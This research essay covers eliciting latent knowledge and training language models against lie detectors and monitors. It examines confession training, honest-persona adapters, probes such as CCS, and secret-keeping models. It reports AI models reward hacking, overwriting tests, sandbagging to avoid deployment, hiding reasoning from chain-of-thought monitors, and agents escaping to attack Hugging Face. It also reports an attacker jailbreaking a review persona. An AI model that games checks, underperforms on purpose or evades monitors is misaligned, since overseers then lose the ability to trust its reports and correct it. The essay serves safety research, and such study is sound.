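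The experimental results were roughly consistent with this. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the lies vanished as β rose, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At very low values of β, the answers collapsed into one vague formula. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training.

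This advice may be hard to follow with larger models. DPO usually produces less capable models than methods that explore, and developers of reasoning models use increasingly low values of β. In one variation, a better reward model generally led to more lying, because it was better at recognising which lies the labelling had rewarded. More capable reward models may need fewer examples to recognise these lies. However, lie detectors that read activations become more accurate as models grow, and the researchers found no clear trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

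The detector in this experiment read the activations of the original model, which training left unchanged, so the model in training could get past it only by choosing different answers. In the more important case for ELK, the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, and that model might also learn to represent the same cheat differently inside.

Some experiments that used probes in training had better results. Cundy and Gleave cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by using a probe for it to help choose between a model's answers. For reward hacking, *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) used a small Qwen model that learned to cheat in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps. Without any countermeasure, it then cheated 79% of the time in the test environment. When a monitor flagged an attempt, the researchers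 either penalised it or left it out of the parameter updates. They compared these two methods using four monitors: one that was always correct, the same monitor with deliberately lowered accuracy, a probe, and a language model acting as judge.

In 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared several countermeasures on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in two environments. In one, the model could overwrite the tests that graded its programs. In the other, a medical chat, part of its reward was for sycophancy. The best countermeasures produced models that performed about as well as models trained without the loophole. These results show that training against an imperfect detector doesn't always end in evasion. But the researchers knew the loopholes in advance, and a small model that can overwrite a test has little need to find a subtler cheat. *Designing Effective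 Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also from 2026, adds a third environment and says researchers still have a limited understanding of how to use monitors during training.

### Penalise, discard, repair or keep separate

When a detector flags an attempt, developers can penalise it, discard it, repair the weakness it exploited, or only record the verdict. They can also reward a model for an honest report separately from the task itself. These choices differ in how strongly they favour behaviour that evades the detector.

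The numbers below use the same invented rewards to roughly compare kinds of cheat. Each number is how much more reward a kind of cheat earns, on average, than the 0.3 for honest work. Training makes a cheat more common if its number is positive. A discarded attempt counts as a difference of 0 because it has no effect on the model.

| What developers do with a caught cheat | Always caught | Caught half the time | Never caught |
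|---|---|---|---|
| Give it −1 | −1.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Give it 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Discard it | 0 | +0.35 | +0.7 |
| Record it and leave the reward alone | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

The gap between a cheat the detector always catches and one it never catches measures how much the model gains by evading the detector. The gap is 2 with the penalty, 1 with a reward of zero, and 0.7 when developers discard the attempt. It is zero if they only record the verdict, but training then reinforces every cheat.

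Discarding therefore puts less pressure on the model to evade the detector, but it also does less to discourage cheating. The cheat that the detector catches half the time spreads faster than it would with a reward of zero, because the model learns from the cheat only when it goes undetected. A penalty stops that cheat, but it gives the model a stronger incentive to find one that the detector never catches. Which is better depends on how likely the model is to find such a cheat, which developers usually don't know.

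Repairing the training environment avoids much of this trade-off. If a detector catches a cheat once, developers can find the weakness that made it possible and fix it, and later attempts then fail whether or not the detector would have noticed them. Even a poor detector can be enough for this. Suppose that it catches a certain kind of cheat only 1% of the time. The chance of catching it at least once in n independent attempts is

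1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. A penalty would hardly discourage this cheat, but a repair would end it. Repairs do require somebody to understand the weakness, and some tasks have no clean fix. If a model earns its reward by persuading a human judge, for instance, developers can't patch the judge. Cheats that the detector never catches also survive every repair.

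Developers can also use one detector to set rewards and keep another for later checks. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the second detector also catches every obvious cheat and the same half of the subtle ones. The share of cheats it catches then also falls from 90% to 50%, even though its results never affected a reward. A probe and a monitor that reads written reasoning may share fewer mistakes than two monitors that read the same text, but developers have to test this.

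A detector doesn't stay entirely separate if developers act on its results. If they train 20 models and release the one with the fewest alarms, they select weakly against the detector. That choice conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the detector, while 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts in training can convey up to 10,000 bits. The danger grows if developers repeatedly adjust and retrain a model until the alarms stop.

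OpenAI uses probes in its training runs as part of a system that can alert people, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The probes first check a model's activations for suspicious patterns. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Those agents had never trained against the system, so the replay can't show how well it would work against a model that had.

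### Keeping written reasoning away from graders

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the company recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors that read it. Graders should still penalise attempts to hack the training environment, and developers should use AI agents and manual review to clean up the training data. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models in use inside or outside the company.

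Companies have found it hard to keep graders from seeing models' chains of thought. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown them to graders in some earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of training episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the same mistake affected 8% of episodes for three models, including Claude Mythos.

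OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and the company's score for how well monitors could read the models stayed about the same. The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused.

The rest of the concern is about rare events. Suppose the model mentions having a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 episodes in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change. The reviewer thought it unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, that the training had taught the models to leave out such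 mentions. If it had, monitors might still catch a harmful action, but researchers would have lost evidence that the model had a dangerous goal.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it. Redwood Research points out that training a model's outputs can change its chain of thought even when no grader reads it. A model can also learn to leave things out by training on text from an earlier model that did so. The reviewer thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading.

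GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical report as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of control over written reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In March, OpenAI had found that its reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought.

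When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors.

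The company reports that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop could reflect better behaviour, but a model that reveals less in its reasoning might also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Similarly, at round 5 of the toy model, the number of alarms has halved but cheating has fallen by only about a quarter.

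The evidence doesn't yet show that grading caused the change. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run some layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning in activations before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. If reasoning moves out of the text, a monitor that reads the text will miss it, even if no grader has ever seen a chain of thought. OpenAI says its findings show the importance of methods that examine more than written reasoning.

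The trend has continued. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now checks during training, as well as before deployment, how easy a model is to monitor.

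According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI will give them selected versions of its models from different points in training. They could use these to test whether the same monitor catches less as training goes on, which a count of alarms can't show.

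## Can a model be trained to report its own cheating?

MacDermott's idea was that a coding model probably knows when it cheats, but it has an incentive to hide cheating if admitting it lowers its reward. Since late 2025, several research groups have tried to remove that incentive, or to train models to describe their own misbehaviour anyway. Their additions to the model resemble the reporter in the SmartVault and raise the same doubt, because the model may learn to write whatever report the grader would accept instead of reporting what it knows.

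### A confession that costs nothing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to write a second output, called a confession. OpenAI tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer, then asks for a report with three parts:

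1. A list of all the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones.
2. An analysis of whether the answer met each of them.
3. Any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores only the report, for completeness and accuracy. Developers don't have to label in advance whether the model cheated, so they can ask for reports on ordinary training tasks.

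In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model writes that it can't easily guarantee exact counts. It produces the letter anyway and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which can fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

The confession has no effect on the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where a culprit can collect the reward for turning himself in and also keep the loot. Suppose a cheat earned a reward of 1, and let C be the reward for the report. If admitting the cheat cost the model that 1, honesty would pay only if

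C(admit) − C(deny) > 1.

With separate rewards, the 1 is safe whatever the model writes, and honesty pays if

C(admit) > C(deny).

The drawback is that the cheat keeps its reward, as it does when developers only record a detector's verdict. If developers penalise or discard the episodes that the model confesses to, the model again loses reward by confessing. OpenAI accordingly presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis that does not prevent bad behaviour. Confessions are better suited to repairing the training environment, because a repair does not reduce the reward for the episode that revealed the weakness. A participant in the online discussion of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues suggested reading confessions as bug reports about that environment.

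### Why would the model not lie in the confession too?

The model could try to fool the grader of confessions just as it fooled the grader of answers. Barak and colleagues concede this, but argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes 10% of the time, while a hack fools the grader 50% of the time, so hacking earns more reward for the answer. Let q be the chance that the confession grader accepts a false denial, and p the chance that it accepts a truthful admission. Honesty earns more reward on average if p > q. Even if q is also 50%, p can be much higher, because the model only has to point to the line of code that cheats, and checking that line is easier than searching the whole program for faults.

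OpenAI tested this with the word-counting task, deliberately using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model learned to fool the judge of its answers, which detected fewer and fewer failures. Its confessions improved, however, until it admitted nearly every failure. The confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions, so it wasn't simply confessing to everything. But a miscounted sentence is about the easiest fault to verify once someone has pointed it out. OpenAI also didn't run the same training without a reward for confessions, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from that reward.

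Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it isn't the chance that a given violation goes unreported. That chance would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure.

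Confession training may have improved the model's thoroughness more than its honesty. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed violations to genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. Its researchers also found no deliberate omissions among the errors the model made before confession training. If the untrained model wasn't lying in its confessions, these tests can't show whether the training would stop a model that was. A better test would start with a model that does lie when asked about its behaviour.

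Training made confessions worse on one test. In this test, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%, and it sometimes gives wrong answers on purpose (sandbagging). After training, it often admitted that its answers were wrong without saying that it gave them to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. In the discussion, the researchers agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. Knowing what the model did may be enough for a fixed question such as "Did this program cheat?", but an admission of wrong answers with no motive looks just like an honest mistake.

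Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, which would leave a chain-of-thought monitor with nothing to read. They might therefore remain useful if newer models reveal less in their reasoning. But confessions are less open-ended, since a chain of thought can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors a confession in place of the chain of thought, the monitors often did worse, although the tests mostly measured the influence of hints and biases, which confessions weren't designed to report.

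### A second persona that reviews the answer

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train the honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers, so training it can't change the answers. Developers then switch it on and insert a sentence such as "I have to review my answer for misalignment." The model continues as an "honest persona", which writes a review and ends it with PASS or FAIL.

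The persona learns by imitating example reviews, with no reward involved, so a lot depends on who writes the examples. To avoid training a human simulator, the researchers give the writer information that an outside reader wouldn't have:

1. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a task and two system prompts for it. For a task about reviewing a user's essay, one prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user, while the other is neutral.
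2. The model under study answers with one of the two prompts.
3. Claude compares the answers given under both prompts, and writes a review in the first person as if it had written the answer itself.
4. Claude removes poor examples. The misbehaviour should be real and known to the model, but not obvious from the answer.

This produced 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 topics such as sycophancy and made-up statistics. The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. One of these biases favours answers that needlessly mention countries' populations. Half of the answers in the test exploited a bias.

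| Reviewer | Exploits recognised | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with no persona | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama model reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona trained without topics related to reward hacking | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona with the adapter off while reading the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

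Unlike most of the confession tests, this one started with a model that lied. The honest persona often named the exact bias it had exploited, even though none of the biases appeared in its training examples. An outsider couldn't have guessed them, because they don't exist in real reward models. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results from the best of two to four review instructions, so the percentages may slightly overstate how well the method works.

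The result shows that the persona can use knowledge that the model otherwise denies having. It doesn't show that the persona remembers why it wrote a particular answer. A reader with a list of the invented biases could also spot an irrelevant population figure, and the ordinary Llama model in the comparison had no such list. The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. With the adapter off while the model reads the answer, the persona works from the same activations that the model had when writing it. If the persona mainly relied on a memory of its own reasoning, this version might be expected to do best, but it did worse. (Dietz and colleagues suggest that switching the adapter off also keeps the persona from learning to mark suspicious passages as it reads.)

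The persona was bad at detecting made-up statistics unless it had been trained on them. A model that invents a figure may never represent it as false, in which case there's no knowledge to elicit. An automated attacker that targeted the review itself also manipulated the persona into passing a harmful answer after about four attempts on average. Adding the sentence "I notice I am being jailbroken" to the instruction protected one model through 50 attempts but didn't protect another.

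### Learning from planted habits

If researchers plant a behaviour in a model themselves, they know the correct report without having to judge the model's answers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of copies of a model M and gave each a known habit. One copy downplays fire risks, and another introduces errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. The researchers then trained a single adapter A to make every copy describe its own habit. Let Δᵢ be the change to the parameters that plants habit i, x a question such as whether the model behaves unusually on certain prompts, and y the correct description. Training adjusts only A, to minimise the average of

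−log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A).

This makes the correct description as likely as possible for every copy. In a second stage, a judge compares reports with the known habits, and the adapter learns to produce accurate reports rather than invented ones.

The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had built in different ways. One collection contains 56 models with hidden habits, all trained not to admit them. An investigating agent had ten guesses per model, and only one had to be right. It identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. On a copy of the Llama model that exploits invented biases, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, while the model alone admitted two. The adapter never revealed the aim behind these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

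The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to report one of the habits it was trained on even when a model has none of them. On two models that sandbag, or hide their abilities, 33.0% of its reports mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of its reports on similar models that don't sandbag. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the adapter gives models introspection in the strict sense, meaning access to facts about themselves that they couldn't get from their training data.

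The adapter also differs from what MacDermott wants, because it reports a model's general habits, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, and not whether the model cheated in a particular episode. That would help someone audit a finished model, or a version saved halfway through training, but it wouldn't show which of 10,000 programming attempts deserve a reward.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models on an even simpler task, admitting factual mistakes, and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The trained models scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed objectives and false alarms, while the original model lied and scored 0. Honesty about one topic can therefore carry over to a quite different one. But the test was easy in one respect. The hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what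 it had read, and nobody had to find a fact in its activations.

### Describing a better grader

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* accepts that the grader is weak and adds a label to every training prompt describing how the grader judges answers. At deployment, the label describes a better grader than any the model saw in training. The hope is that the model learns to give the answers each described grader would rate highly, and so tells the truth when the label describes an ideal grader.

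In one experiment, a small Qwen model checked whether a user had added two numbers correctly. If the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, the grader's "suggestibility". In training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label showed the model how high s was. The researchers then set the label to zero and counted how often the model agreed with a wrong sum. It did so 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three.

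This wasn't a very demanding test of generalisation. In half the training examples, s was below 1, so correcting the user already earned more than agreeing. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen, and people can check the sums anyway. In a second experiment, a model trained only on politically slanted articles became more even-handed when the label specified no bias. Its score rose from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the same model without the slanted training scored 82.0%.

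Neither experiment asked a model to report cheating. To use the method for that, developers would have to describe a grader that knows everything the model knows. Such a grader would accept only the truth, so simulating it would produce the same answers as telling the truth. But the model would never have seen that grader's verdicts. It might instead simulate the cleverest human reviewer it can imagine, like the reporter in ARC's game that simulates the best-informed human. The researchers also worry that a model may disregard the label and respond to the graders it thinks really exist. They expect it to take the label at least somewhat seriously, but they are uncertain.

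### Translation or simulation?

Critics of confession training recognised in it the problem posed in 2021. One commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues called the method mostly a rediscovery of the starting point of the ELK contest. Another objected that when a model does something people would hardly notice, a human simulator reports that everything is fine or admits to some harmless slip. Checking that report is as hard as checking the original work, so the advantage that Barak and colleagues claim for honesty disappears.

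The same critic gave an example in which the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. In the earlier notation, q is 99.9% and p is 95%, so silence has the higher expected reward. Honesty would have the higher expected reward only if the penalty for a caught omission were more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession.

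The researchers replied that they were exploring such a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering, as well as ways to give the grader more computing power than the model. Their main argument is that a model can rarely predict exactly what the grader will miss, so confessing is safer, since the model can supply the evidence against itself. They also hope that honesty in confessions can become a reflex the model can't suppress, like always writing an exclamation mark after the word "apple". The model could then lie only by tricking itself, perhaps by adding misleading text before the confession, which they said nobody yet knows how to prevent.

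This reply is convincing for cheats that a grader would often catch, but less so for disguised ones, because a model doesn't need to predict the grader perfectly to see that 0.1% is less than 5%. The critic accepted that confessions would probably help with blatant hacks, but doubted they would help with much more intelligent systems or with work that is hard to judge.

Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that training mostly strengthens abilities and characters that a language model already has. If one of those characters is an honest reporter, enough good examples could make it dominant despite a few bad labels. The reply was that the bad labels all push the model in the same direction, towards simulating a human reviewer. Honesty must therefore start with a large enough lead over simulation, which the penalty provided in Christiano and colleagues' formula. Nobody knows which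 of the two starts ahead. Developers already train models to be honest in general, but language models also spend most of their training predicting what people would write.

Planted cheats could strengthen the incentive to be honest, because they let developers reward an honest report even where an ordinary grader would have missed the cheating. With the critic's numbers, honesty would earn more reward on average than concealment once roughly 5% of the opportunities for tampering were planted, provided the model couldn't tell which. A model that recognises the planted cheats could confess only to those. The problem is worse after deployment, where a model might be almost certain that no training will follow, for instance because no developer would have thought to plant the opportunity it has found.

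No one has yet shown which kind of report these methods produce, but the two should come apart in four tests:

| Test | The report follows what the model knows | The report follows what a grader would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a planted cheat that the grader can't recognise | Admits it | Says nothing is wrong |
| An honest solution looks suspicious to the grader | Denies cheating | Confesses to a cheat that never happened |
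| The model reviews a similar answer by another model | Less accurate | About as accurate |
| Developers delete the answer before asking for the report | Still partly accurate | No better than a guess from the task |

The first test is informative only if developers have never rewarded the model for confessing to that kind of cheat. Otherwise, the model could pass by simulating a grader who knows about the cheat. Developers also need good evidence that the model knew it was cheating.

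The invented biases in Dietz and colleagues' study come closest to the first test, and the persona did very well on them. The adapter's false reports are a bad sign on something like the second test, because they describe plausible habits that the model doesn't have. Barak and colleagues wanted to know whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, but had not yet tested this. Dietz and colleagues propose training on reports written without seeing the answer, which would allow the fourth test.

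The researchers did run an experiment similar to the third. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to review its own answers, then swapped the system prompts so that answers written under a biased prompt appeared with a neutral one, and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When a Gemma model was instead trained and tested on reviewing a Qwen model's answers, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Gemma couldn't have drawn on its own reasoning for answers it never wrote, so the researchers attribute the 4.5 points to surface clues and the remaining 4.7 to knowledge of its own reasoning. They call the split approximate, and a model may also be better at reading text in its own style. On this estimate, the persona was translating and simulating in about equal measure.

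## How much of what a finished model knows can be recovered?

Developers can also question a finished model, or read its activations, without first training it to report on itself. To measure how much these methods recover, experimenters need facts that the model knows and they can check. They have mostly used ordinary questions with known answers, or secrets they planted in the model.

### Searching the activations for truth

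In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a model knows without using its answers or any human labels. A method that never sees human labels can't learn to copy the mistakes in them. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers add "Yes" to make one text, x⁺, and "No" to make another, x⁻. They run both through the model and record the activations. Since one set of texts always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", they subtract each set's average to remove this obvious difference. They then train a probe

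p(x) = σ(θ·z + b),

where z is the adjusted activation vector for text x, θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a number, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The hope is that p(x) will be the probability that x is true. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the average, over all questions, of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the two is close to zero. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, for example, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

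This formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so a probe that gets every answer backwards can do equally well. Burns and colleagues scored the probe by whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, though they also describe a way to decide without labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap. Placing wrongly answered questions before the real one, to mislead the models, had little effect on most models but lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS remained accurate on UnifiedQA, scoring 82.1% before and 83.8% after, so the model had apparently still worked out the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

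A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula has nothing specifically to do with truth. Let h(q) be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now set

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The human simulator also passes this test, because someone who believes a statement normally rejects its negation.

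The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds them, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, the task was to say whether a film review was positive, and the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each text at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

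They then replaced the random word with a sentence about what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, the text described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions those views affected, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to CCS's assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent difference left is knowledge.

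Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe. If the character is a human reviewer, this is the problem ARC described in 2021.

### Models that err on cue

Mallen and colleagues wanted models that definitely knew the right answer but gave the wrong one. They trained "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In prompts with "Bob", a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high, and a city counts as being in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They made 96 quirky models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

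In the most demanding test, the researchers trained a probe on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of a dataset) and applied it to Bob's hard ones (the hardest quarter). For sums, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. In Alice's examples, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to track either. The two differ only in Bob's examples, much as the SmartVault's two reporters differ only when someone has tampered with the camera.

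The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Let A be this value for the probe being tested, A₀ for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and A₁ for one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

(A − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀).

On Bob's hard questions, A₀ was 0.53, A₁ was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between A₀ and A₁. The figure was 89% when the researchers didn't restrict training to easy questions. The best probe was an ordinary supervised one that read the activations for both the "true" and "false" versions of each answer. CCS recovered 54% of the gap, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including hard ones, even though learning from unlabelled questions was supposed to be its advantage.

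What a probe tracks also depends on which layer it reads. In the middle layers, probes usually tracked the correct answer regardless of whose name was in the prompt, but in later layers they sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested probes on questions like those they were trained on, and chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. Developers could follow this rule without any examples of dishonest answers.

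On one model, Mistral 7B, the average share recovered fell from 63% to 41% when the researchers varied the prompt format. CCS fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while the best supervised method only fell from 87% to 83%. The researchers normally planted the mistakes by adjusting a small set of added parameters. When they retrained the whole network instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%.

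These experiments give grounds for optimism, because a probe could have learned to predict the model's output and mostly didn't. But they leave out the human simulator's main advantage, which is that it gets every easy question right and fails only where people can't check. Bob gets easy questions wrong too, so the labels on Alice's easy questions already penalize a probe that follows his rule. To imitate a human simulator, experimenters could train a Bob who errs only on hard questions, and also include his opinion in Alice's prompts. Each probe also answered only one kind of question, so the experiments test single-fact elicitation.

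### Secrets that a model denies having

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep a word secret, as in the party game Taboo (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*). The model gives hints about the word without ever saying it, and the word never appears in its training data. Both ordinary questioning and reading the model's internals revealed the word.

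Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, extended this to three families of models:

| Family | The secret | An example of how the model uses it | What the auditor knows in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about Olympic victories and wedding rings | There is a secret word |
| Secret instruction | An instruction hidden in the prompt in a code called Base64 | Describes the first smartphone in the style of a telegram | There is an encoded instruction |
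| User's gender | Whether the user is male or female | Recommends 18 mg of iron a day to a woman and 8 mg to a man | The model knows the user's gender |

Each model also learned to refuse when asked for the secret directly. The researchers checked that the models knew the secret by giving them tasks that required it. The models did about as well as an ordinary model with the secret in its prompt.

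The auditor was another language model, smaller than the one it was questioning. It saw one exchange, received some extra information from an elicitation method, and then had to guess. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction, which is harder to guess exactly. (For the instruction, GPT-4 rated how close the best guess was in meaning, so those percentages are average ratings.)

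Some of the methods require access to the model's activations. The logit lens applies the network's final step to the activations of a middle layer, which gives the words the model would produce if it stopped there. A related method finds the words whose internal representations are closest to the activations. Sparse autoencoders break the activations down into a few active features, and the auditor can read a description of each feature or see the words most similar to it. Another method adds random noise to the activations and shows the auditor the resulting answer. The other methods in the table below use only the model's text.

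The most successful method was much simpler. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In a variation, they had the model write the next message from the user, starting with words like "Yes, it's:". The idea is that the model has learned to keep secrets when it speaks as the assistant, but not as the user.

The results for questions that directly asked for the secret were:

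| What the auditor received | Taboo word | Secret instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Words from the logit lens | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Words closest to the activations | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1% | 26% | 87% |
| Words closest to autoencoder features | 3% | 42% | 61% |
| An answer written with noise in the activations | 1% | 17% | 57% |
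| An answer after many examples of assistants giving away secrets | 2% | 18% | 56% |
| An answer that the researchers had started | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| The user's next message, which the researchers had started | 7% | 97% | 98% |

Random guessing gets the user's gender right half the time, so the scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. No way of reading the activations was best for all three secrets. Feature descriptions worked well for gender but hardly helped with the secret word. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which method to trust.

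All the methods did badly at recovering the Taboo word when the researchers asked the model for it directly. They explain that a model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so the secret may not be in the activations at that moment. When they asked instead for a hint, which the model needed the word to give, the auditor guessed correctly 42% of the time from the hint alone and about 85% of the time with words read from the activations. In a control test, the auditor received the same kind of information from the original model, which had no secret, and did worse than with the hint alone.

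An auditor should therefore give a model a task that depends on the knowledge, as well as asking whether the model has it. The SmartVault's predictor already uses its knowledge whenever it forecasts the video. But a model that knows about a security hole in a program may not use that knowledge if it can answer the question without it.

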